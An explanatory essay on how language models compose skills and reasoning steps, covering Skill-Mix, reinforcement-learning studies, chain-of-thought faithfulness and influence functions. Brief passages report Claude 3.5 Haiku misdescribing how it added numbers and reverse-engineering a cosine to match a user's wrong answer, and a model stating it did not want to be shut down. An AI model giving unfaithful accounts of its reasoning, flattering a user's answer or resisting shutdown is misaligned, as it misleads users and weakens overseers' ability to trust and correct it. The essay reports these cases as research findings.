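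One request was for a text about dueling that used metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism, which applies a general tendency to a particular case. GPT-4 wrote about a duelist who compared the certainty of victory in "this dance with steel" to that of an object falling. He called himself nimble, like most duelists of his reputation, and said only uneven ground could defeat him. The answer had four sentences instead of three, but GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check its work. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for a test with four skills.

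The table gives results for the strictest version of the test. The researchers excluded 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name. A model succeeded on a combination if GPT-4 gave full marks to at least one of its three attempts.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 3% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
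| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 6% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 22% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

The three LLaMA-2 models give the clearest comparison of size because they shared their training data and methods. The larger ones did better at combining two skills. The pattern is less consistent across model families. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, succeeded on 20% of pairs, while Xwin-LM, with 70 billion, succeeded on 38%. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they remain useful because Yu and colleagues used them to estimate how many of its successful combinations were new.

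### How many combinations were new?

A list of 1,000 skills contains more than 8 trillion possible sets of five. The actual test used only the 84 skills left after exclusions, which form about 31 million sets of five, or 3.1 billion combinations when each set is paired with one of 100 topics. RedPajama, the open collection the researchers used as a stand-in for GPT-4's training text, has up to 50 billion sentences. Because there are more sentences than combinations, the argument can't rest on the number of combinations alone and also requires an estimate of how often the skills occur together.

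Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 check random three-sentence passages for individual skills and topics. They estimated that the average skill appears in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that contain a given combination of five skills and a topic is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.068

At most 6.8% of these combinations can therefore appear in the collection. For six skills, the limit is about 0.1%.

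GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of combinations with five skills and 8% with six. The least favourable assumption is that it succeeded on every combination it could have seen. If s is its success rate and c is the share of combinations in the collection, the new share of its successes is at least

(s − c) / s = 1 − c/s

This gives at least 43% for five skills and 99% for six. Yu and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that more than a third of the successes were new. They present this as evidence that GPT-4 was more than a "stochastic parrot", a critical term for a program that only imitates its training text.

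In the following calculations, small changes to the assumptions eliminate the result for five skills. A minimum of 0% means that every success could have been a combination from the training text.

| Change to the assumptions | Minimum new share, 5 skills | Minimum new share, 6 skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 99% |
| Each full set of skills occurs together twice as often | 0% | 98% |
| The training text has 2 trillion tokens, not 1.2 trillion | 5% | 98% |
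| Skills and topics are more common in longer passages | 0% | 56% |

The last row adjusts for a difference in length. The researchers measured frequencies in three-sentence passages, but allowed up to four sentences for answers combining five skills and up to five sentences for answers combining six. The calculation assumes that each frequency rises in proportion to length.

The guarantee for six skills holds until full sets occur together about 80 times as often as the researchers assumed. Small correlations could compound to use up most of that margin. Six skills form 15 pairs, and if each pair occurred together a third more often than chance, and these effects multiplied, the full set would occur about 75 times as often as chance. Yu and colleagues checked that pairs of skills were independent, which makes this less likely. Some texts, such as guides to rhetoric, use many of these skills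 together, but the researchers did not check larger sets because that would have taken too much computation.

The success rates also rest on few examples. The researchers tested 100 combinations of each size and dropped those that contained a common skill. Random selection would leave about 39 combinations of five skills and 32 of six, so GPT-4's rates correspond to about five successes with five skills and three with six. With three fewer successes, the result for five skills would no longer guarantee any new combinations. A single success would be enough for six skills, since one in 32 is far above 0.1%.

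GPT-4 therefore probably wrote texts with combinations of skills and topics that did not appear in its training text, and the evidence comes mainly from the tests with six skills. But these texts combine skills fairly loosely. A metaphor and a red herring can both appear in a paragraph about sewing without either depending on the other, whereas the second hop in the Dallas question depends on the first.

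### Practice with two and three skills

Fine-tuning can also improve this ability. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small models on 13,957 successful texts by GPT-4, each using one, two or three skills. In the texts that combined skills, all the skills were literary or rhetorical. The researchers then tested the models on skills from other categories, such as logic and everyday physics. The fine-tuning texts had used these held-out skills only one at a time. The table gives the success rates for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

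| Fine-tuning texts | 2 held-out skills | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

In the second row, training on single skills raised the model's success with one held-out skill from 46% to 87%, but barely helped it combine three or more. The larger gains required training on combinations, and they carried over to skills that had never appeared together in training. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 1% to 26% with four held-out skills and from 1% to 13% with five, although its training examples combined at most three.

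Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combination. Their result goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only combinations as large as those in the training text. GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the answers, so it might have favoured its own style. The researchers repeated the LLaMA-2 tests on the full list of skills with Claude 3 Opus as the grader and found the same overall pattern.

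The model also learned more efficiently from texts with more skills. After training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills, LLaMA-2 scored 1% on sets of four skills from the full list. After training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which used three skills, it scored 11%. This fits the earlier evidence that a model learns more about combination from varied material than from additional material of the same kind.

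These models generalised from practice far better than Karmim and colleagues' small models did with facts about invented people, possibly because the tasks differ. The Skill-Mix prompt names and defines every skill, and the model can work them into its answer one at a time, without first having to find an unstated link between facts. Learning to satisfy several stated requirements may transfer more easily than learning to chain facts internally, but neither study tested this directly.

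### Smooth gains and sudden jumps

A model that gets steadily better at each skill can seem to acquire a combined ability all at once. If a task needs k skills and each works independently with probability p, all of them work with probability pᵏ.

| Chance that each skill works | All 5 work | All 10 work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
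| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

When a task requires ten skills, raising the success rate on each skill from 50% to 80% raises success on the whole task only from 0.1% to 11%. Raising each skill from 80% to 99% then brings the whole task to 90%. Someone who tested only the full task would see several models fail and then a slightly better one succeed.

GPT-4's results on the strict version of Skill-Mix show the same effect. Yu and colleagues also recorded the average fraction of requested skills that appeared correctly in an otherwise acceptable answer. Using that fraction as p, we can roughly predict how often GPT-4 earns full marks.

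| Skills requested (k) | Average fraction correct (p) | Predicted full marks (pᵏ) | Actual full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 79% | 31% | 12% |
| 6 | 76% | 19% | 8% |

The fraction of correct skills falls slowly as the task requires more skills, but the rate of full marks falls sharply. The prediction works well up to four skills and is too high for five and six. Skills may interfere with each other when they have to share a few sentences, though with so few combinations, some of the gap could be chance.

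Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent cases are a "mirage" produced by the choice of measure. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, performance can appear to jump even though a finer measure, such as the number of wrong tokens, shows gradual progress. The Skill-Mix figures support this argument, since the same answers look very different under the two measures. But a user who needs all five skills benefits only when the model uses all five correctly, so its usefulness does change abruptly even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

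Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, accept Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about measurement but suggest that some jumps also have a deeper cause. In their theory, two skills become linked once they have occurred together often enough in training. They assume that a language model can combine any two skills joined by a path of such links. A model that has learned to combine A with B and B with C can therefore combine A with C, even if A and C never occurred together in training.

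Random graphs have a well-known threshold. If skills have fewer than one link each on average, they form many small, separate groups. Above one link, a single large group appears and quickly absorbs most of the skills. If c is the average number of links per skill, the share γ of skills in the large group satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

The share of skills in the group, γ, is 58% at c = 1.5 and 94% at c = 3. The model can combine any skills that all belong to the group, so it succeeds at a task with m skills with probability at least γᵐ. For five skills, this minimum rises from 7% to 74% when c doubles from 1.5 to 3. More advanced skills need more training before they connect, so performance on a task that draws on several levels can improve, level off and improve again. Nayak and Varshney infer that a plateau may precede another jump.

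Much of this argument depends on the assumption about paths, which Karmim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. Nayak and Varshney derive the jumps and plateaus from their equations and do not measure links between skills in a trained network. Their model shows that a real threshold is possible, but the smoother explanation, pᵏ, accounts for many of the same curves with fewer assumptions.

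Evidence from actual training runs partly supports the idea that combined skills build on simpler ones. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to a trillion tokens of training. They tested the models on 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or translating it, and 38 tasks that chained simple ones together. For each model, they recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

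The order was similar across models from different developers, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task passed the threshold no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it passed before only one of its parts, and in three it passed before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word.

Part of this pattern follows from pᵏ, the chance that k independent steps all succeed when each succeeds with probability p. If two steps each work 80% of the time, a task that needs both works only 64% of the time. Each step must reach about 89% before the task reaches 80%, so a combined task would usually pass an 80% threshold later than its steps even if joining them required no further learning. The choice of measure mattered here too, because the agreement between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues set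 each threshold relative to a model's own best score on the task.

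## How do written steps build many relations into an argument?

A model can join only a few relations in a single pass, but writing steps down removes this limit. Once the model has written "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" is part of its input, and every layer, including the lowest, can use it on the next pass. The model can then combine that result with other relations. If it can make three hops before each written step, ten steps could take it through thirty. The remaining limits are how much text the model can handle and how often it makes mistakes.

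Writing can also help a model use information that its network already encodes. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a long list of words made by wandering from square to square. The models' internal vectors came to mirror the grid. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, open models were right only about 40% of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%. Leading commercial models that wrote long chains of thought had some success without the coordinates, but not reliably.

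### Why local experience makes steps useful

Reasoning can improve a model's answer even though it adds no new data about the world. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes this benefit to the locality of experience, meaning that most texts discuss a few closely related things. An encyclopedia article on France names the capital and an article on Paris describes the city's climate, but few articles on countries describe the climate of the capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then answer a question about the capital's climate by combining two relations it has often seen. The separate literatures on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome that Swanson connected had the same structure.

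An example with invented figures shows what a model gains. Gardening texts report that the apple harvest is poor after 80% of late frosts and in 10% of years without one. Trade texts report that the price of cider rises after 90% of poor harvests and 20% of good ones. No text mentions frost and cider together. If frost (A) affects the price (C) only through the harvest (B), then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

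where the sum covers both kinds of harvest. This gives

P(price rise | frost) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%

P(price rise | no frost) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 27%

If one spring in four has a late frost, the price of cider rises in about 39% of all years. A model whose training text never mentions frost and cider together may answer 39% whether or not there was a frost. When asked about a year with a frost, a model that first writes a step about the harvest will write "poor harvest" in 80% of its attempts and then give a 90% chance of a price rise. In the rest, it will write "good harvest" and give a 20% chance. The average over many attempts is the correct 76%, although no single attempt gives that figure.

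Prystawski and colleagues tested this with ten artificial worlds, each containing 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. For each world, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples, each listing a variable and some of its near neighbours. They chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables that did not influence each other directly, and kept the two variables in each pair from appearing in the same sample. Then they asked each model for the probability of one variable given the other.

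The models made much more accurate estimates when they first generated values for the variables in between. This worked almost equally well whether the researchers or the models chose those variables. Irrelevant variables didn't help. When the models answered directly, they tended to give the overall frequency of the variable they were asked to estimate, like the 39% in the cider example.

The benefit of written steps depended on which variables appeared together in the training samples. When each sample listed nearly all the variables, the steps made little difference. When samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the models did not learn links reliable enough to chain. For pairs that had appeared together in local samples, direct answers were already almost perfect. Local training with written steps gave accurate estimates after about 120 million tokens. A model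 trained on nearly complete samples, which included the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to match that accuracy with direct answers.

Prystawski and colleagues also prove a simple version of the result. In a chain of variables where the training data shows only adjacent pairs together, estimates that go through the intermediate variables are less biased than direct ones. The proof assumes that a model assigns equal probability to each possible value when it has no evidence. Their transformers used overall frequencies instead, which the theorem does not explain. Relations in natural language are also much richer than those between yes-or-no variables, so the experiment supports the explanation but does not establish how much of the benefit in commercial models the explanation accounts for.

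### How errors accumulate

A longer chain of steps is more likely to contain an error. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ, as with tasks that need several skills at once.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

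Making a tenth as many errors allows a chain ten times as long.

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, uses compounding errors as part of a broader argument about the limits of transformers. The researchers tested models on long multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, representing each solution as a graph of steps. Accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew. They argued that the models matched fragments of solutions seen in training rather than learning a general method.

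Those models came before developers trained models to reason at length, so their scores are out of date. GPT-6 Astra can solve most competition mathematics problems without writing any steps, and the long proofs of 2026 depend on many steps all being right. Small models still show the decline. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on operations such as inserting items into lists and trees. Accuracy fell much faster with length when the model had to carry out a sequence of operations rather than just one, because an early mistake could corrupt everything after it.

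### Checking, retrying and searching

The formula pⁿ assumes that mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose that a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and that the model rewrites each rejected step. At 99% accuracy per step, about one accepted step in 1,000 is wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%.

Checking each step can greatly reduce how much a model must write to complete a long argument. At 90% accuracy per step, a model that can check only the final result would need about 38,000 attempts on average to get a 100-step chain right. With a perfect check after each step, it would need to write only about 111 steps in total. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method between these extremes, in which the model writes one step per paragraph, gives the number of the step it thinks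 is wrong, and starts again from there.

These calculations are optimistic if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model. A model that misapplies a theorem may accept that step when checking it, and may repeat the mistake when it tries again. Running a program or using formal proof-checking software avoids this problem, but only for work that can be written as a program or a formal proof. For other questions, a common method is to sample many chains and take the most frequent answer. This works well when correct chains agree and incorrect ones give different answers, but badly when most chains make the same mistake.

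A step can also be valid and lead nowhere. Suppose an argument needs ten steps, each with three valid options, and only one of the 59,049 possible sequences reaches the conclusion. If the model can recognise a dead end immediately after each step, it has to examine at most 30 options. Real dead ends are seldom so obvious, and much of the difficulty is judging which unfinished arguments are promising. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026), a position paper that surveys this research, reports that extra computation at the time of use has sometimes let smaller models beat much larger ones with the same total computation.

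### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

Developers train models to write long chains of steps largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Because this method rewards only chains the model has already written, it might only select among abilities the model already has.

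Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving each at least once in 256 attempts. If training then raises its success rate to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

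Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this, since the researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this test used only two problems. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning keeps a model within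 the range of problems its base model can already solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend that range.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion using a task that no base model could have seen in training. They invented 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. One function removes repeated neighbours, turning "aab" into "ab", and another puts brackets around each letter. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned each function separately. The researchers then trained it further on some of the functions and tested it on compositions of the others, hiding the definitions during both steps.

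| Further training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions for two functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

The third model also reached about 15% on compositions of four functions, up from 1%. Before this training, most wrong answers to three-function problems ignored the composition. Afterwards none did, and most mistakes came from applying a single function incorrectly. The ability also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, but only if the model had already learned the basics of the game. Accuracy on three-number problems was then 35%, compared with about 17% without the training on strings.

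Yuan and colleagues also measured pass@k. On compositions of one or two functions, the base model caught up with the trained model when both had more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On compositions of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier tests used problems the base models could already solve, which left little to learn.

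Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this explanation by controlling all of a small model's training. The model first learned arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning did not improve its pass@128 within that range, whatever problems the researchers used. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, improved pass@128 on problems beyond the original range. Problems that are far too hard provide almost no successful attempts to reward. The two camps had therefore tested different levels of difficulty.

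Later studies still disagree about what counts as new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning, models that knew only one method scored 50% to 60% on longer puzzles. A model that knew both had first chosen between them at random, but it learned which method suited which puzzle and scored at least 95%. The researchers saw existing methods improve but no new ones appear, and they regard longer chaining as an improvement of an existing method.

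*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) suggests that models can build new reasoning steps during reinforcement learning. A model that began with elementary rules for rewriting symbols learned to merge several rewrites into valid single steps, which it then reused on other problems. Within 16 attempts, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to simplify logic circuits found compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chess. On easy puzzles, training strengthened moves the model already preferred, while on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent.

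Rewarding a model for correct short combinations can lead it to produce long ones that the base model would practically never write. Suppose a model correctly passes the result of one function to the next 10% of the time. Chaining five functions takes four such joins, so all of them work in one attempt out of 10,000. If practice with pairs raises the reliability of each join to 80%, all four work 41% of the time. Success on the long chain has risen about 4,000-fold, even though the base model could easily have written every rewarded attempt. Both camps can therefore be right, since the model combines elementary relations it already had into a long chain that is new in practice.

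The studies agree more closely that models need practice at combining what they have learned. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, models trained on two skills separately usually failed problems that required both. A study by He and colleagues found the same with data structures, but training on sequences of operations also maintained or improved performance on single operations. *Composition-RL* (2026) built training problems by making the answer to one problem an input to another. On tests that chained three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. Karmim and colleagues' small models needed similar practice to combine facts in a single pass.

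### What makes a chain coherent?

Written steps form a coherent argument only if terms keep their meaning, each step follows from the premises or earlier steps, and the conclusion uses those steps. Suppose a model writes that frost ruined the harvest and that a poor harvest raises the price of cider. The conclusion that cider will cost more follows only if both sentences concern the same crop. If the first is about apricots, both sentences may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

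He and colleagues represent the dependencies as a graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second needs the first one's result. A written solution is in a valid order if every step comes after the steps it depends on. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can work out the two partial products in either order, but it needs both before it can add them. To add them, it has to retrieve the earlier product as well as the latest one. Such branching problems were harder for their models than simple sequences.

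Researchers can also use the graph to test the reasoning along with the answer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue counted a solution as correct only if its steps, their dependencies and their values all matched the problem's graph. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers during training improved accuracy and reduced the number of answers the model reached through invalid reasoning.

Next-token training can produce this kind of order because the training text contains many well-ordered arguments and each new step depends on what the model has already written. Experiments by Prystawski and colleagues in artificial worlds suggest that this training can also teach models to choose relevant steps. Models that chose their own intermediate variables covered every route of influence between the two test variables 70% of the time after training on groups of related neighbours, compared with 34% after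 training on unrelated groups.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the structure of models' solutions to Countdown. The models reused familiar parts in arrangements absent from training, but they learned balanced arrangements such as (7 − 3) × (5 + 2) before deeply nested ones. They had lasting trouble with nesting on the right, as in 2 × (3 + (7 − 5)), possibly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the 2 and the 3 before working out what they apply to.

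### Do the written steps reflect the computation?

A coherent chain of written steps may still not match how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one internal route estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had carried the one, the method taught in school. In another case, a user asked for a calculation involving a cosine that Haiku could not compute, and said they had got 4. Haiku wrote a value for the cosine that led to 4, and the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the user's number.

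Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions the hint when the hint changes its answer. According to Wang, some studies find that models trained to reason at length mention such hints more often than other models do, but still far from always. In other studies, researchers can predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct before it has written out the relevant reasoning. They can then stop the reasoning early with little or no loss of accuracy, so some of the later text contributes little to the answer.

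The extra passes through the model that come with writing out steps may matter more than the words themselves. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens give much of the benefit of written steps. Wang uses such evidence to argue that researchers should treat reasoning as happening mainly in the model's internal activity, with the written chain as a partial view of it. But few of the experiments hold computation constant while changing only the meaning of the steps, and Wang presents the conclusion as a working hypothesis that may not apply to every task.

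How much a model relies on its written steps depends largely on the length of the problem. If it can answer in a single pass, its written explanation may play no part in the answer. But a model cannot compute a hundred dependent results in one pass, so later steps have to use information from the text it has already written. That text could still omit a motive or contain a step the model ignored. Wang reports a similar pattern in safety research, where reading a model's chain of thought is most useful for detecting harmful behaviour that the model can carry out only by working through the steps in writing.

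## Can an output be traced to the texts behind it?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers could follow the calculation inside the network, but they could not see which training documents had taught it to add that way. Training-data attribution methods estimate which documents shaped a given output. A related but simpler approach is to search the training text for the output's exact words.

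### Searching for the same words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the training text. A sentence of 12 tokens contains eight 5-grams, so if the training text contains six of them, the sentence has a 5-gram novelty of 25%.

This figure means little without a comparison to human writing, because long n-grams are nearly always new. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, and even a routine email contains many ten-word sequences that nobody has written before. In 2024, William Merrill and colleagues compared text from the open Pythia models with human writing. For sequences of more than four tokens, the models' text was less novel. Text was also less novel when it came from larger models or from models set to pick only likely tokens.

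Michael Aerni and colleagues, also in 2024, gave popular chatbots ordinary tasks such as writing a letter or a tutorial. Up to 15% of the resulting text consisted of snippets of at least 50 characters that also appear on the internet, and in the worst cases the entire answer could be found there. Texts that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped with the internet far less. Most of what a chatbot writes is therefore not a verbatim copy of a passage that long.

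The OLMo models' training text is public, so all of it can be searched. In 2025 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released OLMoTrace, which searches several trillion tokens within seconds of an answer. It highlights long, distinctive passages that appear word for word in the training text and links each one to documents that contain it. A user who doubts a claim can see where the same words occur and read the surrounding text. The developers warn that these documents did not necessarily cause the answer, since a model can produce a common phrase without relying on any particular document that contains it.

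A search for exact words also misses borrowed ideas in new wording. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked two models factual questions in English and often found the answers in documents in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese. An English answer based on one of these documents could have an n-gram novelty of 100% and still contain no new idea.

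### What if a document had counted for more?

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. Training runs cost millions of dollars, so nobody can do this for more than a few of the billions of documents. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic adapted the method to large language models in 2023.

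Training looks for weights that give a low average loss over all documents. Suppose one document x counted slightly more than the others. The best weights would shift a little to suit x, and this shift would change the probability of the answer. The influence of x is the rate of that change:

influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) lists how the loss on the document changes as each weight increases, and ∇f does the same for f, the log-probability of the answer. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move. Dividing by H makes the estimated shift small in any direction that would make the model's predictions on other documents much worse.

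With a single weight, the calculation is ordinary arithmetic. Suppose that increasing the weight lowers the loss on the document at a rate of 2, so ∇L(x) = −2, and raises the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 3. If H is 4, the influence is

−3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5

If the document's share of the average rose by 0.01, the log-probability of the answer would rise by about 0.015, making the answer about 1.5% more likely. A document has positive influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely, even if it shares no words with the answer. A document that pushes them the other way has negative influence.

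A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They treat the layers as independent, include only the feed-forward weights and hold attention fixed. The simple formula assumes that training has reached the best possible weights, which is not true of large language models. Grosse and colleagues therefore derived a version for models whose training is unfinished.

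They applied it to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test, a model had written that it did not want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential documents shared phrases such as "continue existing" with this response but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest, they were related in meaning, with themes such as survival and AI systems with humanlike emotions. Influence between languages was also much stronger in the largest model, so an English document could affect a Korean or Turkish answer. In Ruis and colleagues' summary, larger models rely on training text that is more abstractly related to what they write. However, documents lost nearly all their influence when they stated the same relation with its two parts in reverse order.

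### Facts and methods

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they work through problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same text. For each model, they chose 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Both models had to find the slope of a line. The smaller one also had to do two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one had to solve linear equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers chose problem types that each model solved at least 80% of the time. Half of the factual questions were ones the model got wrong.

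The researchers then ranked 5 million training documents, each 512 tokens long, by their influence on each response. They used this sample of 2.5 billion tokens because ranking the whole training set for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model, even with the approximations.

If the models solved problems by retrieving stored answers, documents containing those answers should be among the most influential. The researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, or the top 0.01%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found answers to 55% of the factual questions but only two of the mathematical ones, even though they accepted an answer whose steps came from separate documents, such as one containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21. For the larger model, they found answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the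 mathematical ones. The lower factual figure may be because that model's questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

Documents near the top for mathematical questions tended to show how to solve the problem. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one with the formula

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

or a computer program that applied it. For the smaller model, this was true of 16 of the 20 slope questions. One of these documents was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about slopes. Posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the sample as a whole. They were also overrepresented among documents that made the correct steps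 less likely, so having more code in the training text does not always help.

The researchers found further evidence by comparing questions with each other. Every one of the 5 million documents had a score for each question, so they could calculate how closely the scores for any two questions agreed. The scores often correlated for two questions of the same mathematical type, but not for most pairs of factual questions. A document that helped with one slope, for example, also tended to help with another. The method of solution probably explained most of this agreement, and the formatting of the steps explained some of it, because control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation.

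Ruis and colleagues call this information about how to reach a solution "procedural knowledge". The slope formula is a learned relation, and applying it to new numbers is a modest form of combination, since the answer need not appear in any document. The influence scores for different types of mathematics were mostly uncorrelated, so the study provides no evidence that the models combined methods from different subjects.

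Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, after the researchers adjusted for the amount of information in each answer. This suggests that the models drew on many documents, each contributing a little. In the larger model, however, the highest-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact repeated in many documents before it can recall it, but say noise could also explain the difference.

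### Could the sample have missed the answers?

A small sample of the training text is more likely to include common methods than rare answers. If it covered 1% of the text, a solution that appeared in one document would have a 1% chance of being included, whereas a formula that appeared in 1,000 documents would turn up about ten times. The models could therefore be copying solutions that the researchers never saw.

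Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely. In a random part of their sample, they found documents with individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and none of those documents ranked in the top 500. The models apparently did not rely on these documents, although they could have. This check is less convincing for whole solutions and for harder problems, because they found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions and only three steps for all the slope and equation questions together. For slopes, the better evidence is that documents with the formula were influential for so many different questions.

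Influence functions also may not measure what researchers want. Ruis and colleagues tested theirs on a smaller set of documents used for fine-tuning. When they removed the most influential documents and retrained the model, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. But Zhe Li and colleagues found in 2024 that influence functions performed poorly on most of their tests with language models. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached stable weights. They also blamed a more basic problem, which is that a change in a model's weights does not always produce a matching change in its behaviour.

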